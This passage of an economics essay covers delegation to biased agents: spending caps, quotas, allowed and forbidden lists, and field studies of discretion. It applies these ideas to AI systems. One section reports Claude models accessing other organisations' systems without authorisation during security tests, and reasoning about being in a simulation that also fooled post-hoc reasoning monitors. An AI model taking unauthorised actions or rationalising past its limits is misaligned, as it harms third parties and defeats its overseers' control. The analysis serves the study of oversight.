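
−(a − θ − λ)² = −(a − θ)² + 2λa − 2λθ − λ².

The first term is the school's payoff, and the last two don't depend on the mark. Her bias therefore affects her choice only through 2λa, which adds up to 2λ times the total of all the marks. If the school fixes the total, she can't change that part, so she maximises the school's payoff.

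If the class average is fixed at 50 and a class deserves an average of 56, the teacher gives each student 6 marks too few. The school's typical error still falls from 12 marks to 9, assuming that marks can go a little below 0 or above 100. But a teacher who prefers middling marks could satisfy the same rule by giving all ten students 50. Frankel shows that the school should fix the variance of the marks as well as their average if it thinks the teacher may exaggerate or play down differences between students.

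### Capping a combination of actions

Head office usually has some idea which way its manager is biased. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, extends the ordinary cap to this case. If the manager's biases are constant, the best rule can be a ceiling on a weighted average of her actions. According to Kleiner's restatement, this rule is optimal when losses are squared and the states are independent draws from the same normal distribution.

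The algebra for the teacher also gives the weights. If the manager's bias differs between decisions, her payoff is head office's payoff plus twice the sum of each action multiplied by its bias, so head office should limit that sum. Suppose she wants to spend $20,000 too much on equipment and $10,000 too much on travel. A dollar of equipment should then count twice as much towards the ceiling as a dollar of travel. If she also wants to spend $10,000 too little on maintenance, maintenance should count negatively, so each extra dollar she spends on it lets her spend another 50 cents on equipment.

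When the bias is the same everywhere, a ceiling on total spending is enough. The manager meets it by cutting the same amount from her preferred spending at every branch, so the error is the same at each. The ceiling then works exactly like a cap on a single decision that depends on the average need. The average of ten independent needs varies much less than a single need, so head office can set a ceiling that is nearly right every year.

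The table gives the expected loss per branch in the uniform example with a bias of $20,000. The ranking rule corresponds to the list of marks. The last two columns assume the manager can reduce a branch's spending slightly below zero, perhaps by selling equipment.

| Branches | Separate caps of $80,000 | Ranking | Fixed total | Best ceiling on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0293 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0293 |
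| 2 | 0.0293 | 0.0556 | 0.0417 | 0.0259 |
| 10 | 0.0293 | 0.0152 | 0.0083 | 0.0081 |
| 100 | 0.0293 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

With N branches, the loss per branch is 1/(6(N + 1)) under ranking and 1/(12N) under a fixed total. The combined loss under a fixed total is therefore always 1/12, the same as head office would lose by fixing the budget of a single branch. Under separate caps, the combined loss grows with each branch added.

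For ten branches, the best ceiling is just over $500,000, and the manager nearly always reaches it. Knowing the size and direction of her bias then helps very little, because a fixed total of $500,000 works almost as well and can be set without that knowledge. The knowledge helps a lot when there are only one or two branches.

### When the total is wrong

Quotas can harm a strong class graded on a curve or a doctor with unusually sick patients. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, bound this harm. If a doctor must prescribe three medications to 200 patients in fixed proportions, chance variation in who turns up causes at most 10% of patients, on average, to get the wrong one. If the quota understates the need for one medication by a percentage point, that mistake causes fewer than 2% to get the wrong one, even when the doctor has a great many patients.

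The damage can exceed the original mistake because one wrong prescription can cause another. A doctor who has used up one medication gives the next patient the second-best one, which may leave too little of the second medication for someone who needs it. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no rule without payments offers a better guarantee against decision errors than a quota. A limit on the share of patients an AI may select for treatment would be a quota of the same kind.

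Needs that rise and fall together are a more serious problem, because averaging no longer removes the variation. If all ten branches always needed the same amount as each other, a fixed total would give each $50,000 regardless of need, with a loss of 0.083 per branch. The ceiling of just over $500,000 would lose 0.056, and separate caps would still lose 0.029. In this example, a fixed total is worse than separate caps when the correlation between each pair of branches' needs is more than about 0.35, however many branches there are.

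McGovern and colleagues argue for separate limits because of the same risk. A firm whose branches all depend on the same economy should therefore expect a fixed total to work less well than the table suggests. The firm could adjust the total according to something it can observe, such as national sales, if that accounts for most of the movement the branches share.

### Deciding one thing at a time

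The teacher sees all ten students before she marks any of them, but a manager often has to approve one project before she learns about the next. She can't rank projects she hasn't seen. Head office can still give her a list of budgets and let her use each one once.

Such a list is less effective because she may use up a large budget too early or save it for a project that never comes. With three decisions in the uniform example, Frankel finds that it achieves 30.5% of the possible gain from delegation, compared with 50% if she sees all three states in advance. The list also requires closer agreement between the manager and head office. Using the large budget on a middling project today makes sense only if she expects the next one to be worse. The two may rank known projects the same way but disagree about whether a middling one is better than a gamble on the next. With squared losses, this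 disagreement can't arise because both judge a gamble by its average state.

*Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies how long to let an agent continue a project that may not work. The agent values successes more than the principal does, so the agent wants to keep trying for too long. Only the agent knows how promising the project looked at the start. The best rule is a deadline that moves as results come in, which Guo's slides call a sliding deadline.

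Suppose a good research project produces a result in 30% of months and a poor project does so in 10%. Each month without a result multiplies the odds that the project is good by 7/9, and each result multiplies them by 3. If the company starts at even odds and stops the project once they fall below one to two, the team has three months to produce a result. Each result then extends the deadline by a little over four months.

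A team that starts out pessimistic gives up before the deadline, though still later than the company would like. The most optimistic teams have to stop too early. In this respect the deadline acts like a spending cap. Guo also finds that the rule is time consistent, meaning the company won't want to change it later. A team that stops early reveals its pessimism, but by then the company has nothing left to take back.

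### When the principal cannot commit

A principal who can go back on its word may still keep it if it will need agents' help again. Alonso and Matouschek, in *Relational Delegation*, study a long-lived principal who deals with a series of short-lived agents and can overrule any of them. They find that when the agents' preferences differ only slightly from the principal's, letting the agent decide below a threshold is best for almost all distributions of the state.

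In the uniform example with a bias of $20,000, head office gains 0.04 by cutting a manager's request for $50,000 to the $30,000 her branch needs. But if later managers hear about it and stop revealing anything, head office has to set every future budget without their information, and loses 0.083 each year instead of 0.029. Keeping its promise to approve such requests is worthwhile if it values next year's payoff at 43% or more of this year's. With a bias of $40,000, it gains 0.16 by overruling her and loses only about 0.009 more each year afterwards, so the threshold rises to 95%. Alonso and Matouschek find that outsourcing the decision can be best only if the principal is sufficiently impatient, since it would then be tempted to break any promise that left it able to interfere.

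When the same agent returns every period, the principal can also reward restraint with more discretion later. In *Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020), the principal decides each period whether to freeze spending or let the agent choose, and the agent would like to adopt every project. Suppose one project in five is good and earns head office $3 million, and each of the others loses it $1 million. If a manager adopts every project, head office loses an average of $200,000 per project, so it would freeze spending if it dealt with her only once. If she adopted only the good projects, it would gain an average of $600,000 per period.

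Head office can get a manager to pass up a bad project now by allowing her some bad projects later. If she values next year at 90% of this year, it has to offer her about 11% more for each year she waits. Lipnowski and Ramos point out that head office cannot commit to reward her indefinitely, because once it had promised enough bad projects, it would rather freeze spending than allow them. The best equilibria use what they call a "Dynamic Capital Budget", which has two regimes and makes the manager's discretion depend on how she used it before.

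When decisions repeat, the principal has something to lose by breaking its word. But when there is only one project to choose, patience can help the agent. In Li's (2023) *Full Discretion is Inevitable*, the principal sets a new restriction each period until the agent picks a project. If the agent picks nothing, the principal may conclude that the permitted projects aren't available and permit more. If the agent is patient enough to wait for this, the principal gives her full discretion in the only equilibrium.

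### What a limit on the total leaves open

A total works well when the decisions are separate, their effects add up, and no single one matters much more than the rest. Frankel shows that losses can still shrink towards zero when some decisions matter more than others, provided each one's share of the total importance becomes negligible as the number of decisions grows. If one of ten decisions carries half the importance, the loss from a suitably weighted fixed total is 0.023 instead of 0.008. If it carries 90%, the other nine are too minor to restrain the agent's choice on it, and the loss is 0.068, more than twice the loss from separate caps with a bias of 0.2.

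The manager must also have the same kind of preferences about every decision. A grading curve makes a lenient teacher choose who gets the top marks, but it doesn't stop her from giving them to her favourites. Similarly, a manager with a pet project could spend $500,000 on one branch and nothing on the other nine while staying within the total. If that branch needed $50,000, the squared error there would be about 20, compared with a combined 0.4 if she overspent by $20,000 at all ten branches. A cap on an AI's total impact would have the same weakness if one permitted action could do most of the harm.

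Adding a cap on each branch would prevent this, but it would sometimes deny money to a branch that needs it. Even both limits together are not enough if the combined effect of several decisions differs from the sum of their separate effects. A hospital with ten backup generators can safely switch off any one for repairs, and perhaps any five, but switching off the last is far worse than switching off the first. A limit that counts every generator equally doesn't account for this difference, so the hospital needs a rule about which generators can be off at the same time.

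## What if the principal cannot list every option?

The basic model assumes that the principal knows every option the agent has, and that the agent cannot take a forbidden action. A hospital writing a rule about its generators meets the first assumption, because it knows how many it has and what staff can do with them. But either assumption can fail. A purchasing manager may know of suppliers that her employer has never heard of, and a spending limit won't stop her from overspending if the payment system lets every order through.

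### Options only the agent knows about

In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) study a principal who has never thought of some of the available actions and so cannot permit them. Before learning the state, the agent may tell the principal about more actions. The principal then picks the delegation set from the actions it knows about.

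Head office can think of any sum of money, so suppose instead that the manager must buy one machine, and machines exist at every price. The right machine for her branch is equally likely to cost anything from zero to $100,000, and she always wants one that costs $20,000 more. If head office knew about all the machines, it would let her buy any that costs up to $80,000.

If head office knows of no machine priced near $80,000, the manager does best to hide those priced between roughly $63,400 and $96,600 and reveal the rest. Head office must then decide whether to allow the $96,600 machine. The manager would choose it over the $63,400 machine whenever her branch needed more than $60,000, and in those cases the need averages $80,000. On average, the first machine would therefore cost $16,600 more than the branch needs and the second $16,600 less. This leaves head office indifferent, and the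 model assumes that it then allows what the manager prefers.

Hiding the moderate machines gets her permission for one that a fully informed head office would refuse. Her expected loss falls by about two thirds, while head office's expected loss rises from 0.029 to 0.036. That increase cancels about two thirds of the reduction the best cap would have achieved compared with full discretion.

In the uniform example, the agent wants to hide every option within 0.83b of the best cap, so a more biased agent hides more. She can hide less if the principal already knows of an option near the cap. If head office knows of a $75,000 machine, she can hide only machines priced between $75,000 and $85,000. If it knows of one at exactly $80,000, she gains nothing by hiding any. A principal with little time for research should therefore look for options near the cap it intends to set.

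Auster and Pavoni also surveyed about 1,400 retail investors in Italy. Those who knew less about finance reported that advisers had offered them fewer products, and they saw those products as more extreme. This fits the model, although advisers may have had other reasons for offering them fewer products.

In the machine example, head office could allow "any machine up to $80,000" without naming one, and the manager would have no reason to hide anything. Auster and Pavoni rule this out because a principal who permits actions by description does not know which actions the description includes. A price limit is enough only if price is all that matters, but a machine that head office has never seen might be dangerous to operate.

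### Letting the agent propose options later

Head office could instead keep its list and let the manager propose another machine once she knows what her branch needs. Suppose the branch needs a $50,000 machine and she proposes one for $70,000. If head office knew the full range of machines, it could work out the need from her proposal and would want to refuse. But if it has only just heard of this machine, it does not realise that she could have proposed one for $69,000 or $71,000. It concludes only that she prefers this machine to those on the list, as she would for any need between about $46,700 and $63,300. Across that range, approval lowers the average squared error by about a quarter, so head office approves.

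Approving the proposal is a mistake in this case, because she would otherwise have bought the $63,400 machine, which is closer to what the branch needs. Auster and Pavoni show that the principal still gains on average from considering such proposals if the original list stays the same and filling gaps in it never hurts.

The original list sometimes changes. A manager who can fill the gap later wants the gap to start as wide as possible, because a wider gap gets a more expensive machine onto the list. The table shows head office's expected loss in the example.

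| Distance from $80,000 to the nearest machine head office already knows | Loss with a fixed list | Loss if she can propose more later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0293 | 0.0293 |
| $10,000 | 0.0317 | 0.0310 |
| $20,000 | 0.0363 | 0.0347 |
| $30,000 | 0.0363 | 0.0383 |

Head office gains from accepting later proposals if it already knows of a machine within about $24,000 of its ideal limit. Otherwise, it does better to refuse them. Research on incomplete contracts, which leave some eventualities open, has mostly treated renegotiation as a drawback, but here it can help the principal use options it could not have named in advance.

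### Judging one project at a time

A principal may know what kinds of projects exist and how to value them, but not which ones the agent could carry out this year. In Armstrong and Vickers's model, the principal can check the project the agent chooses but never sees the ones the agent passed over.

Approving every project with a positive value to the principal is too lenient if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects. The principal loses almost nothing by refusing a barely worthwhile project. If the agent has another permitted project, she will choose that instead, and it will probably be worth more to the principal.

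Let u be a project's value to the agent and v its value to the principal. Armstrong and Vickers show that the best rule is to approve the project if v is at least r(u), a threshold that depends on u. At the threshold, the principal's gain from approving the project equals its expected gain from the agent's next-best permitted project, counting zero if she has none. If the principal puts no weight on the agent's payoff, the threshold rises with u, because the more the agent values a project, the more likely she is to be passing over others.

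In one example, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, v is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the two are independent. The number of available projects is random, with an average of μ (it follows a Poisson distribution). The rule is then

r(u) = μu/(4 + μu).

If the agent has four projects to choose from on average, a project she values at 1 must be worth at least 0.5 to the principal to be allowed, and one she values at 0.5 must be worth at least 0.33. With 50 projects on average, the threshold for her favourite kind of project rises to 0.93. An agent with many options therefore gets very little discretion. She should get more if the projects she likes also tend to be good for the principal.

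Armstrong and Vickers developed the model to study mergers. A competition authority may want to maximise the total gain to firms and consumers, but a firm will propose whichever possible merger is most profitable. In the same example, if a firm has four possible mergers on average, the authority should ignore profits and approve only mergers that do not harm consumers. If the firm has fewer on average, the authority should accept some harm to consumers in return for higher profits.

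The rule changes when the agent has to search for projects. The threshold is then a straight line. If neither party minds waiting, the line slopes downwards, so the principal is more lenient towards projects the agent likes. The hope of finding such a project keeps the agent searching, and the principal may even approve some that it would rather not have.

All these thresholds require the principal to know how many projects the agent is likely to have and what they are likely to be worth. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, study a principal who has no such probabilities and uses minimax regret. Suppose a project's value to the principal can be anything from 0 to 1, and its value to the agent anything from m to 1. The earlier version of the paper, Guo and Shmaya (2022), gives the following rule for a single proposal:

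- If v is at least 1/(2 − m), approve the project.
- Otherwise, approve it with probability m/u.

If m is 0.5, the principal always approves projects worth at least 0.67 to it. It approves other projects half the time if the agent values them at 1, and more often if she values them less. These probabilities give the agent the same expected payoff, m, whichever of these other projects she proposes, so she has no reason to hide the ones the principal would prefer. The principal's largest possible regret is 0.33.

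If m is zero, the principal's largest regret is 0.5. Suppose project A is worth 1 to the agent and 0.5 to the principal, while project B is worth 0 to the agent and 1 to the principal. If the principal approves A, the agent will propose it even when B is available, and the principal misses out on 0.5. If the principal refuses A and the agent has no other project, the principal again misses out on 0.5.

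Letting the agent propose both projects halves this regret. The principal approves A half the time if she proposes only A, and picks A or B with equal probability if she proposes both. Proposing B as well therefore doesn't lower her chance of getting A, and the principal's regret is 0.25 in both cases. Guo and Shmaya prove that allowing more than two proposals would not reduce the largest regret further.

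The principal must be willing to reject a worthwhile project at random, and Armstrong and Vickers doubt that many principals could commit to this in practice. Guo and Shmaya suggest that something similar happens in universities, where departments can be sure that the administration will approve an appointment only if the candidate is outstanding.

### Allowed lists and forbidden lists

If the principal knows every possible action, listing the allowed actions has the same effect as listing the forbidden ones. The choice matters when someone discovers a new action, because a list of allowed actions rules it out, while a list of forbidden actions permits it. Auster and Pavoni point out that a list of forbidden actions also gives the agent no reason to reveal new actions, since the principal can respond only by banning them.

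Suppose head office forbids every machine it knows of above $80,000 but has overlooked one at $120,000. The manager will buy that one whenever she would like to spend more than $100,000. The oversight raises head office's expected loss from 0.029 to 0.045, more than the 0.040 it would lose with no limit. A manager who wanted a $105,000 machine would buy it if there were no limit, but under the incomplete ban she buys the $120,000 one.

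Gaps in an allowed list do less harm in this example. If head office leaves every machine between $40,000 and $60,000 off the list, its expected loss rises only from 0.0293 to 0.0300.

If the overlooked machine were cheap and useful, a forbidden list would work better, because the manager could buy it at once instead of waiting for approval. Forbidden lists therefore suit settings where most new options are harmless and delays do a lot of harm, while an allowed list is better when a single unforeseen option could do serious damage. The wider an AI system's reach, the more of its possible actions its operators are likely to have overlooked, which strengthens the case for an allowed list.

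Armstrong and Vickers's threshold doesn't require a list of options. It can apply to a project that nobody had thought of, but only if the principal can tell what the project is worth after seeing it.

### Limits that may not hold

Now suppose that the principal knows every action but its cap fails with probability q, and that the agent then does whatever she likes. In the uniform example, the expected loss with the best cap is

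(1 − q)(b² − (4/3)b³) + qb² = b² − (1 − q)(4/3)b³.

A cap that holds 90% of the time therefore provides 90% of the benefit of one that always holds. The best cap is still 1 − b, because where it is set doesn't matter when it fails.

This is reassuring only if the principal would have delegated even without a cap. When the agent's bias is large, only the cap makes delegation worthwhile, so the principal may do better to keep the decision if there is even a small chance that the cap will fail.

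| Bias b | Loss if the cap holds | Loss if the cap fails | Failure rate above which a fixed action is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.040 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 0.081 | 0.203 | 2% |

The damage in the example is also small, because the agent never wants to exceed the principal's ideal by more than b. If a breach could cause a loss of 10 on the same scale, a 1% chance of one would add 0.1 to the principal's expected loss. That alone is more than the 0.083 the principal would lose by ignoring the agent.

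### When an AI's boundary was missing

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises built by an outside partner. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions did not say which systems belonged to the exercise. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it adds to released models, as is standard for such tests.

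Anthropic had therefore relied on the test environment to limit what the models could do, and when that failed, the only remaining limit was the models' own restraint. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by checking 141,006 test runs and described them in its first report, in July. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe as the four.

The models responded differently to the missing boundary. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, though in most re-runs it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When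 researchers strengthened that evidence, its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that an AI interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. In the delegation model, the agent's bias affects only which permitted action she chooses. Here it also affected what the agent took to be permitted, so vague limits are riskier than the delegation model implies.

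Biased reasoning can also defeat a second safeguard. If two barriers each fail one time in ten, both fail only one time in a hundred, provided the failures are independent. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The model's restraint and the monitor would have failed for the same reason, so their failures would not have been independent. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

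Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but isolation is not always an option. In a separate test mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If a boundary failed one time in ten, a harmful breach would occur in about 8% of runs with Mythos 5 and 3% with the newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside a simulation. Ordinary rates should also be much lower, because the test was designed to provoke this behaviour.

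Microsoft is trying to make the agent itself respect the delegation set. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, also published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the code is a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), so nobody yet knows how well models trained on it will comply.

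A model that followed such a rule would stay within its limits even when nothing enforced them, but it would sometimes abandon a task that it could have completed with a harmless workaround. The rule would be less effective if the model had concluded that no limit applied. It might not have prevented the Claude incidents either, because the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

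## Does restricting discretion help in real organisations?

Limits on employees and officials improved results in some field studies, while removing a limit improved them in others. The models allow for both, since the value of a limit depends on how biased the agent is and how much it knows.

Researchers have trouble testing directly whether restricting discretion helps. They usually can't observe the state any better than the principal can, so they judge decisions by their results, such as how long a new employee stayed or what an office paid for paper. Organisations also tend to give more freedom to people they trust, so managers with more freedom may do better because they were already better managers. The most useful studies rely on a randomised trial, a sudden change in the rules, or differences between people doing the same job.

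### When the agent's bias outweighs its knowledge

A manager who interviews job applicants learns things that a test can't measure, but may also favour people for the wrong reasons. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied this trade-off at 15 firms that employed people in a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but did not have to follow it. Half of the completed jobs lasted 99 days or less, and staff turnover was the firms' main worry, so the researchers measured success mainly by how long people stayed.

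Introducing the test made new hires stay about a quarter longer, which suggests that its ratings contained useful information. Hoffman and colleagues then studied 445 managers and the 91,000 people they hired after testing began. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, and calculated each manager's exception rate by dividing the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who left about 6% sooner, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers overruled the test only when they had better information, those who did so more often should have hired people who stayed longer.

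The test also helped less where managers often overruled it. It increased job tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

Managers who made many exceptions may have happened to have weak green applicants. To check, the researchers followed applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired first. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired first, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The managers also didn't seem to be choosing more productive workers who would leave sooner. At the six firms with data on output per hour, people hired by managers who made more exceptions did not produce noticeably more.

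These results support allowing fewer exceptions, but not necessarily banning them. No firm in the study banned exceptions, and some managers may have had good reasons for theirs. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been hires made after every green applicant had declined. Hoffman and colleagues mention later theoretical work by Frankel, who found conditions under which a firm should cap the number of exceptions a manager can make.

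Public procurement tests this with more money at stake. In 2011, Hungary began to let public bodies skip open auctions for contracts expected to be worth less than 25 million forint (about $90,000) and instead invite at least three bidders of their choice. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) analysed about 51,000 contracts from before and after the reform.

After the reform, contracts clustered just below the threshold because some buyers set values low to avoid an auction. Firms that won contracts just below the threshold were 32% less productive than those that won just above it. This was partly because the buyers keenest to avoid auctions tended to pick less productive firms even when they held one. After correcting for this in two ways, Szucs estimated that discretion itself raised prices by 6% to 8% and lowered contractors' productivity by 10% to 12%. Buyers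 gave up more contract value to avoid an auction when a politically connected firm was bidding, which suggests that favouritism was one reason they avoided auctions. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also finds that discretion raised prices and led buyers to choose less productive firms.

Szucs's simulations in the 2017 draft favour a much lower threshold, about 6 million forint, but not zero. This matches the standard result that some discretion is better than none, but for a different reason. The buyers who most want to avoid auctions tend to choose the least productive firms, and when the threshold is low they shrink their contracts to stay under it, so less public money goes to those firms. The estimates of prices and productivity show no sign that the buyers' own knowledge improved their choices, but these estimates leave out the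 time and paperwork that a buyer saves by avoiding an auction.

### When the people enforcing the limit are biased too

The person who enforces a principal's limits may have different aims from the principal. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when a government weakens that person's control. It reports a two-year randomised trial with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, involving 600 procurement officers who bought standard goods such as paper and cleaning products.

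Officers normally needed approval from the local Accountant General's office before they could pay a supplier, and the office could delay approval by asking for more documents. In the trial's second year, some officers received about $1,000 in cash to spend without prior approval, and a fixed list of the documents the office could demand for everything else. The prices they paid fell by about 9%, with no change in what they bought. Other officers, who competed for bonuses of up to two months' salary, paid about 3% less, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

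Bandiera and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which officers and approvers may each be aligned or misaligned. Misaligned people may be corrupt, or so slow that suppliers charge more because they expect late payment. The table shows the model's illustrative prices, where 100 is the lowest price a supplier would accept.

| Officer | No approval needed | Aligned approver | Misaligned approver |
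|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Misaligned | 123 | 113 | 138 |

An aligned approver restrains a misaligned officer, but a misaligned approver raises the price whether or not the officer is aligned. If half of the officers and half of the approvers are misaligned, the average price is 121.5 with approval and 111.5 without it. With half of the officers misaligned, approval lowers the average price only if fewer than one in six approvers is misaligned. Even if every officer were misaligned, approval would lower the average price only if fewer than 40% of the approvers were misaligned.

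The trial results fit this account. The researchers roughly measured misalignment by the share of each district's purchases that the office approved only in the last month of the financial year, when unspent budgets were about to lapse. Autonomy made no difference to prices in districts where this share was below 22%, but lowered them by up to 20% where it was highest. Bonuses, by contrast, reduced prices by 6% where approvals were quick and had no effect once the late share passed 48%, since an officer can do little about prices raised by someone else's delays.

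Bandiera and colleagues had not planned this comparison before the trial began, so it is weaker evidence than the average effect. Autonomy was also far from full discretion, because auditors still checked the cash spending after the year ended.

Discretion lowered prices in Punjab and raised them in Hungary partly because it gave buyers different powers in each place. For most purchases, officers in Punjab still had to collect three quotes and choose the cheapest. Hungarian buyers could choose which firms were allowed to compete. *Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement*, a study of Italian government contracts, supports this explanation, finding that discretionary auctions are associated with corruption only when officials also limit competition. A government can therefore free its buyers from prior approval and still require them to compare competing offers.

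### When the agent knows something useful

Pollution inspectors in Gujarat, India, have more factories to watch than they can visit, so the regulator chooses where to send them. It might use that freedom to spare its friends or to find the worst polluters. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a trial in which researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra inspections, so the regulator could not decide which plants received them. Each chosen plant would get one inspection in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. According to 3ie (2019), a partner in the trial, inspections rose from about two to four per plant each year.

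Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report that extra random inspections, which in effect set a minimum number of visits to each plant, improved compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own inspections did. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In an earlier draft, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits imposed about half as much cost on the plant as one in the comparison group.

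The 2018 paper estimates that inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution about three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This figure comes from a model fitted to the trial's results, because the trial added random inspections without removing the regulator's own. The regulator had poor information, but its choices were still far better than chance, as the delegation model predicts when states vary widely. Here, pollution varies so much between plants that even a rough idea of which are dirtiest is very useful.

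Discretion over punishment may be useful for a similar reason. Kang and Silveira's *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* examines how California enforces its water pollution rules. Regulators there punish similar violations quite differently. The paper attributes most of this variation to differences in polluters' compliance costs, and much less to the regulators' own preferences. It estimates that forbidding regulators to tailor punishments would make enforcement more expensive.

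The value of an agent's knowledge also helps explain why limits might suit the hiring managers better than other employers. The managers filled simple jobs in which people worked alone, and the test already captured much of what mattered. They didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect human judgement to be more valuable in skilled work. They cite a study by Li and Agha in which reviewers of scientific proposals provided useful information that CVs and other quantitative measures lacked.

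### Who gets discretion

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran tested the ally principle, that closer allies get more discretion, on major American laws in *Delegating Powers* (1999). They found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when different parties controlled the two branches. Palus and Yackee (2017), in *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy*, found the opposite across the 50 American states, where agencies had less policy discretion in times of partisan alignment, possibly because politicians who agree with one another can more easily pass detailed laws, which leave agencies less to decide.

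Evidence from inside organisations supports the principle more strongly. In the laboratory experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, managers allowed workers fewer projects when conflict was more likely. In Italy, officials under investigation for corruption chose the riskiest kind of auction more often, but administrations with at least one such official used it less. *Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement* attributes this pattern to a central monitor that reduces discretion where it expects corruption. Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic Subdelegation*, found that political appointees in American agencies hand authority to civil servants who share their views. They do so partly to protect their policies from the next administration, which may find the arrangement hard to reverse. The basic model leaves out this conflict between present and future principals because it has only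 one principal.

A principal may also have to choose between an ally and an expert. In *Personnel is Policy*, Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues (2025) examined 35,657 US federal rules and the 14,848 officials responsible for them between 1997 and 2023, and identified the party affiliation of 56% of the officials. An official who was neither an expert in the subject nor aligned with the president had about a 0.4% chance of being assigned to a given rule. Expertise raised that chance by almost 7 percentage points, while alignment raised it by about 0.04 points and had no measurable effect in stricter comparisons.

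Misalignment still seems to slow rulemaking and lead to more court challenges. In an average month, officials completed 3.8% of pending rules, and the rate was about 0.35 percentage points higher for a fully aligned team than for a fully misaligned one. Opponents challenged about a quarter of the major rules in court, and full alignment lowered that share by 7 to 9 percentage points. Yet if agencies had used only aligned officials, they would have lost about 36% of the expertise available for writing rules. The 2026 version of *Personnel is Policy* concludes that agency leaders tend to choose expertise over alignment when they can't have both.

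This pattern would make sense if the officials' knowledge did more good than their bias did harm, but leaders may also have had little choice, because American civil servants have strong job protection. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023) finds almost no change in the party make-up of the career civil service when a new president takes office, and no evidence that political alignment with the president affects careers. It is also unclear whether the public would gain from more alignment, since misaligned officials can restrain a president as well as obstruct one.

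Tighter limits would not remove all the harm from misalignment either. According to the working-paper abstract of the same study, reproduced by The Living Library, cost overruns were 8% larger than average on contracts overseen by misaligned officers, and the evidence pointed to lower morale. A smaller delegation set can correct a biased choice, but it can't make a discouraged official work harder. In Norway, Fiva, Geys and colleagues (2021) used close elections to study political alignment and found that top officials earned more when they were aligned with the politicians in power, which is consistent with aligned pairs working together more productively.

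### Agents far more able than their principals

The researchers in these studies could tell, at least roughly, which decisions had turned out well, because they knew when a new employee had left and what other offices paid for the same paper. Without the test scores and later employment records, the managers' exceptions in the hiring study would have looked like good judgement. If an agent is far more able than its principal, the principal may be unable to judge the results, and so may never learn that a limit was too tight or too loose.

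The agents also knew only a little more than their superiors. A hiring manager knew more about one applicant, and a regulator knew more about one factory, but their superiors could have learned the same things with enough time. None of the studies varied the agent's general ability, so they can't show whether greater ability makes discretion more valuable, because the agent chooses better, or more dangerous, because it pursues its own aims more effectively. Hungarian buyers evaded a limit by setting a lower contract value. A more capable agent could presumably find less obvious ways to evade limits, but these data can't show how many or how harmful they would be.

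All these people also worked under other restraints, such as criminal law, audits and concern for their careers. The studies measured what a limit added to those restraints, or what happened when one restraint was relaxed and others stayed in place. An AI agent may lack some of them, in which case a limit on its actions would also have to prevent misconduct that those restraints deter in people.

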